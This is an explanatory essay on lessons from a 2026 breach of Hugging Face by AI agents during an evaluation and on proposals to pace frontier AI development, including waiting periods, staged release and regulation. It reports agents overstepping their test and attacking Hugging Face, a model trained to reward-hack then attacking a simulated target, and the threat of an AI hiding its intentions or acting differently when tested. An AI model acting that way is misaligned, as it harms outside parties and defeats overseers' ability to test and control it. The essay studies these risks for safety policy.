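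The incidents of 2026 may share causes with some kinds of later catastrophe but not others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach could have caused catastrophic damage if they had been more capable and no better aligned. On this view, the causes of a catastrophe are already visible, and only the scale would change. Yudkowsky expects a dangerous AI to show no sign of bad intentions until it is nearly certain of winning. The agents in the July breach were trying to complete their tests and wrote openly about their plans. Teaching agents to stop when a task is impossible would address what happened in July, but might do nothing about an AI that was hiding its intentions until it could win.

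There may also be very little time to learn from incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimated in September that a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but Christiano also expected a short interval between weak AI systems and very strong ones. The FAA took almost 12 years to move the Washington helicopter route after a near miss in 2013. AI developers may replace a model before investigators have explained its last incident, so the most useful lessons are those that also apply to the next model, such as keeping tests isolated from the internet.

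### How little a clean record proves

A developer might also try to learn from a long period without incidents. Suppose that each run of a model has the same small probability p of a catastrophic failure, and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record that long would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

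e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million runs. At that rate, the next 10,000 runs would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure.

AI agents can easily violate the assumption of independence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had been exchanging messages. If one message can make every agent in a group misbehave, 10,000 runs by communicating agents may provide little more evidence than a single run.

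The bound also no longer holds if the model or its use changes. A company that replaced its model every four months would need about 25,000 clean runs a day to reach 3 million before each replacement. If the new model closely resembles the old one, some of the evidence may still apply, but the formula does not show how much. Test runs also cannot establish how a model behaves outside testing if the model can distinguish the two.

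### Producing failures on purpose

Researchers do not have to wait for a failure if they can produce one safely. Anthropic let a version of Claude earn rewards for cheating, and that version then sometimes attacked a simulated Hugging Face. The experiment put nobody outside the company in danger, but Anthropic knew which attack to simulate because a real one had already happened.

According to Yudkowsky, this method can prevent a catastrophe only if researchers predict all the problems that will appear later, reproduce them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work on the more dangerous system. He doubts that they can do all three.

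Predicting only some of the problems could still be useful, depending on how dangerous the rest are. Suppose that a future AI system has ten independent problems, and that each would cause a catastrophe with the same probability if nobody solved it:

| Chance that each unsolved problem causes a catastrophe | Risk with ten unsolved | Risk with five unsolved | Risk with one unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
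| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | 50% |
| 5% | 40% | 23% | 5% |

Solving half of the problems barely helps if each is as dangerous as in the top row, but it cuts the risk by almost half if each is only as dangerous as in the bottom row. Yudkowsky's pessimism fits the top row. Christiano thinks people mostly do not know how hard the problem is. If he is right, research on some of the failures is well worth doing, even if it cannot cover them all.

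### Introducing models in stages

A developer can also give a new model to a few users with limited tools, watch what happens, and expand access gradually. For loss of control, this staged approach has to start before public release and cover training, testing and use inside the company, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

On 30 November 2026, leaders of two companies proposed stages of this kind. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. The same day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic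 has begun a 14-day version as an experiment.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model to estimate how much time this would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median figures, which are highly uncertain:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
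|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Past investigations give an idea of what testers could do in 60 days. That would have been long enough for Anthropic to correct its first explanation of its models' break-ins, which took 41 days, but not to find the break-in that took it seven months to discover. Companies can search their records faster now that they know what to look for, but a new kind of failure could again take months to notice.

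Increasing AI capability in stages cannot eliminate the critical attempt, because some model will still be the first capable of causing a catastrophe. But smaller steps would make that model more like the ones before it, so earlier lessons would be more likely to apply.

### Slowing down after an incident

Most corrective actions address the causes of one event, but an incident can also justify wider precautions if it shows that people understand or control a technology less well than they thought. Amodei treated the Hugging Face breach this way in September, writing that every frontier developer should act as if the breach had happened to it and calling for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. His other reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

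Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers Wildavsky's objection to anticipation, because researchers can now examine some of the behaviour they are trying to prevent.

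Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as employees.
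- Companies would observe the waiting period before using a much stronger model to build its successors.
- Regulators could stop the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay, and reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The main benefit of the postponement may therefore be the safety work Anthropic does before training starts.

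### Objections to the proposals

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Audits and tests have fixed costs that large companies can afford but small ones often cannot. The principles that Lifland quotes apply to frontier models and companies, so they would not affect most small firms. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. Extending the rules to these models would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

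Sacks had also accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel, and said that METR, Amodei's example of an outside evaluator, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. A public agency could address the concern about METR by choosing the evaluators itself. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) added that the September essay did not mention product liability, which could cost Anthropic far more than audits. Amodei's November essay did address liability. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, it argues that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with AI safety laws.

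Others think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason to believe anyone can build advanced AI safely, and worries that companies could manipulate their risk assessments. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so rules in one country cannot provide enough time.

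Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports a related objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two of Lifland's colleagues. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one at a time could give dangerous development "a stamp of approval". The 3/n bound supports their argument, since no practical number of clean tests can rule out a very rare failure. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

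Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first. He also expects AI to bring many more cures, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A ban would give up some of those benefits, while a shorter slowdown would mostly postpone them. But if Yudkowsky is right, a slowdown would only postpone the catastrophe too, unless people used the time to solve alignment or stopped progress in AI hardware and software worldwide.

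The two governments whose cooperation matters most responded negatively to the September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

Some critics also doubt that Anthropic will fight for its own proposals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. That would have given regulators little power to act on a precursor like the Hugging Face breach, which did little damage.

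The breach is strong evidence that a developer can lose track of what its agents are doing. It is much weaker evidence about how soon a similar failure could become catastrophic, and the case for slowing down depends heavily on that forecast. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law in response. If his estimate of 6 to 12 months was right, between a fifth and two fifths of that time had already gone.
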